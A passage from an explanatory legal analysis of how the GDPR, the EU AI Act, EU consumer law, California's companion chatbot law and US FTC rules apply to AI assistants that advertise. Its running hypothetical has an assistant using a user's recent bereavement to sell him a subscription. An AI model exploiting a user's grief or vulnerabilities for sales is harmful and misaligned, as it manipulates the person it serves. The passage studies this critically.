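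For personalised advertising, by contrast, OpenAI's policy relies on consent. If the user agrees, OpenAI can draw on her past chats, her reactions to earlier advertisements and information from advertisers, which may include what she has bought. If she doesn't, OpenAI relies on legitimate interests to show her generic advertisements based on such things as the current chat, her location and the time of day. Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) announced the arrival of advertising in August, and Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* explains that OpenAI will ask users to opt in before personalised advertising begins. In October, OpenAI's help page still described personalised advertisements as not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

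Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* explains why OpenAI had little choice but to rely on consent. Meta first argued that personalised advertisements were part of its contract with users. Regulators rejected this and fined it €390 million in January 2023. Meta then used legitimate interests as its legal basis, until a ruling by the EU's highest court and a ban by regulators stopped that too.

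Whether the choice is voluntary is more debatable. Clara Westbrook, a data privacy lawyer quoted by Digiday, thinks that people may feel pressured to pay for a plan without advertisements. The pressure is weaker than if refusing personalised advertisements meant losing the service, because users can refuse them and keep the same free plan with generic ones. They have to pay or give up features only if they want no advertisements at all.

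*Purpose limitation* is the rule that applies most directly to Daniel's case. A company must collect data for stated purposes and may not later use it for an incompatible one, unless the person consents or a law allows it. To judge compatibility, the company must consider how closely the purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and any safeguards. Food recommendations and meal kits are related, but Daniel mentioned his mother because he wanted comfort, the information is intimate, and the new use is meant to make him spend money. A regulator would have good grounds to call the new use incompatible.

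The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive categories of data such as health, religion and sexual orientation, but this may not help him because a parent's death is not in itself one of them. A note that he was taking medication for depression would be covered. The regulation also does not protect data about people who have died, so his mother's medical details would generally fall outside it, although the fact that he is grieving is still data about him.

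Daniel also has rights over the record. He can object to the use of his data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. Loomba and Leong note that the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have mistakes corrected. If the assistant had concluded that his mother was dead because he asked what to cook for a friend's funeral, he could demand a correction. California's privacy law gives residents a similar right and treats inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal information.

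However, the GDPR mostly regulates the use of data, and does much less to limit how hard a company may push. If Daniel had knowingly agreed to advertising based on his past chats, the GDPR's general requirement to treat people fairly might still count against a pitch that exploited his grief, but no specific rule would prohibit it. The protection is weaker still if he mentions his mother in the same conversation as the sales pitch, because the assistant then doesn't need his stored history.

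### The AI Act and EU consumer law

The EU's AI Act regulates influence more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned some manipulative uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if all of these conditions are met:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
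2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They lead someone to a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The sentence about Daniel's mother might count as a manipulative technique, particularly if the company had designed the assistant to look for moments of grief. It would be hard to prove that he would not have bought the subscription without it. An experiment can show that a sales method increases purchases on average, but not which customers it persuaded. The largest obstacle is harm, because paying $60 a month for a meal kit he can cancel is unlikely to be a significant harm on its own. The case would be much stronger if the assistant had talked him into spending his savings on a medium who promised to contact his mother.

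The Act also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that small losses add up to significant harm when a company uses the same method on thousands of bereaved customers. The regulator would first have to find the pattern. Under the Act's introductory text, ordinary advertising practices that comply with other laws are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, whether or not they use a hidden or deceptive technique. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, and covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Examples in the introductory text include extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. Daniel's lawyer could argue that a recent bereavement is a social situation, but the text does not settle the point. The ban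 therefore covers a person's circumstances better than the weaknesses a long record can reveal, such as Anna's trust in friendly reassurance.

An older law, the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, fits Daniel's case more closely. It bans aggressive selling. When judging whether a practice is aggressive, courts must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a specific misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. The death of a parent is an obvious example. The directive does not require significant harm.

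The directive requires that the practice significantly limit the average customer's freedom of choice and be likely to cause a purchase he would not otherwise have made. One gentle sentence might not meet that test, but repeated reminders of Daniel's loneliness probably would. The company might also argue that none of its staff knew about his mother, because the information was only in the assistant's memory. A court would have to decide whether a stored note counts as knowledge. The directive applies to dealings between businesses and consumers, so it would not cover an assistant that used his grief to change his vote.

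### California's companion chatbot law

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help are exempt. A general assistant with memory could fit the definition, since memory helps it sustain a relationship, but companies may argue that their assistants are tools for getting things done.

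The law requires operators to make clear that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. They must have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind her at least every three hours that she is talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. Someone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

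If Daniel lived in California and told his assistant that he no longer wanted to live, these rules could matter a great deal. They do little about the meal kit, because he is an adult who knows he is talking to a machine, and the law does not restrict what a chatbot may remember about him or how it may use his grief to sell him things. Although the law is about relationships with chatbots, it also does not require operators to watch for growing dependence in adults.

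### The US Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, including those of AI companies. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Google's parent company Alphabet, to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, make money from engagement and use what people disclose in conversations. Such an inquiry can lead to enforcement, but it does not establish that any company broke the law.

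A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. Daniel's best argument would be that the assistant presented a paid promotion as friendly advice and did not mention the commission. A company that had promised to keep advertising out of its answers would be in an even weaker position.

The same rule can apply when a company changes its terms after people have confided in its product. In 2004 the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out data it had already collected. If Daniel's assistant had no advertising when he told it about his mother, and the company had promised to keep it ad-free, the company would risk breaking the law if it quietly changed its policy and used that conversation to sell things.

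A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. A small loss to each of many people can be substantial, so this test suits a cheap subscription sold to many grieving customers better than the AI Act does. But the FTC's long-standing policy is that emotional harm alone will not usually make a practice unfair. The company would also argue that Daniel could have avoided the cost by saying no. He could reply that it is hard to guard against influence he doesn't recognise, and the outcome would probably depend on how openly the assistant had made its pitch.

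A separate US law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, covers subscriptions that renew automatically. The seller must state the terms clearly, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to cancel. The law requires Daniel's consent to the payment, but not to the methods used to persuade him. If the company disclosed its commission, broke no promises and made cancelling easy, he would have little basis for a deception claim, even though the assistant had used his mother's death to make the sale.
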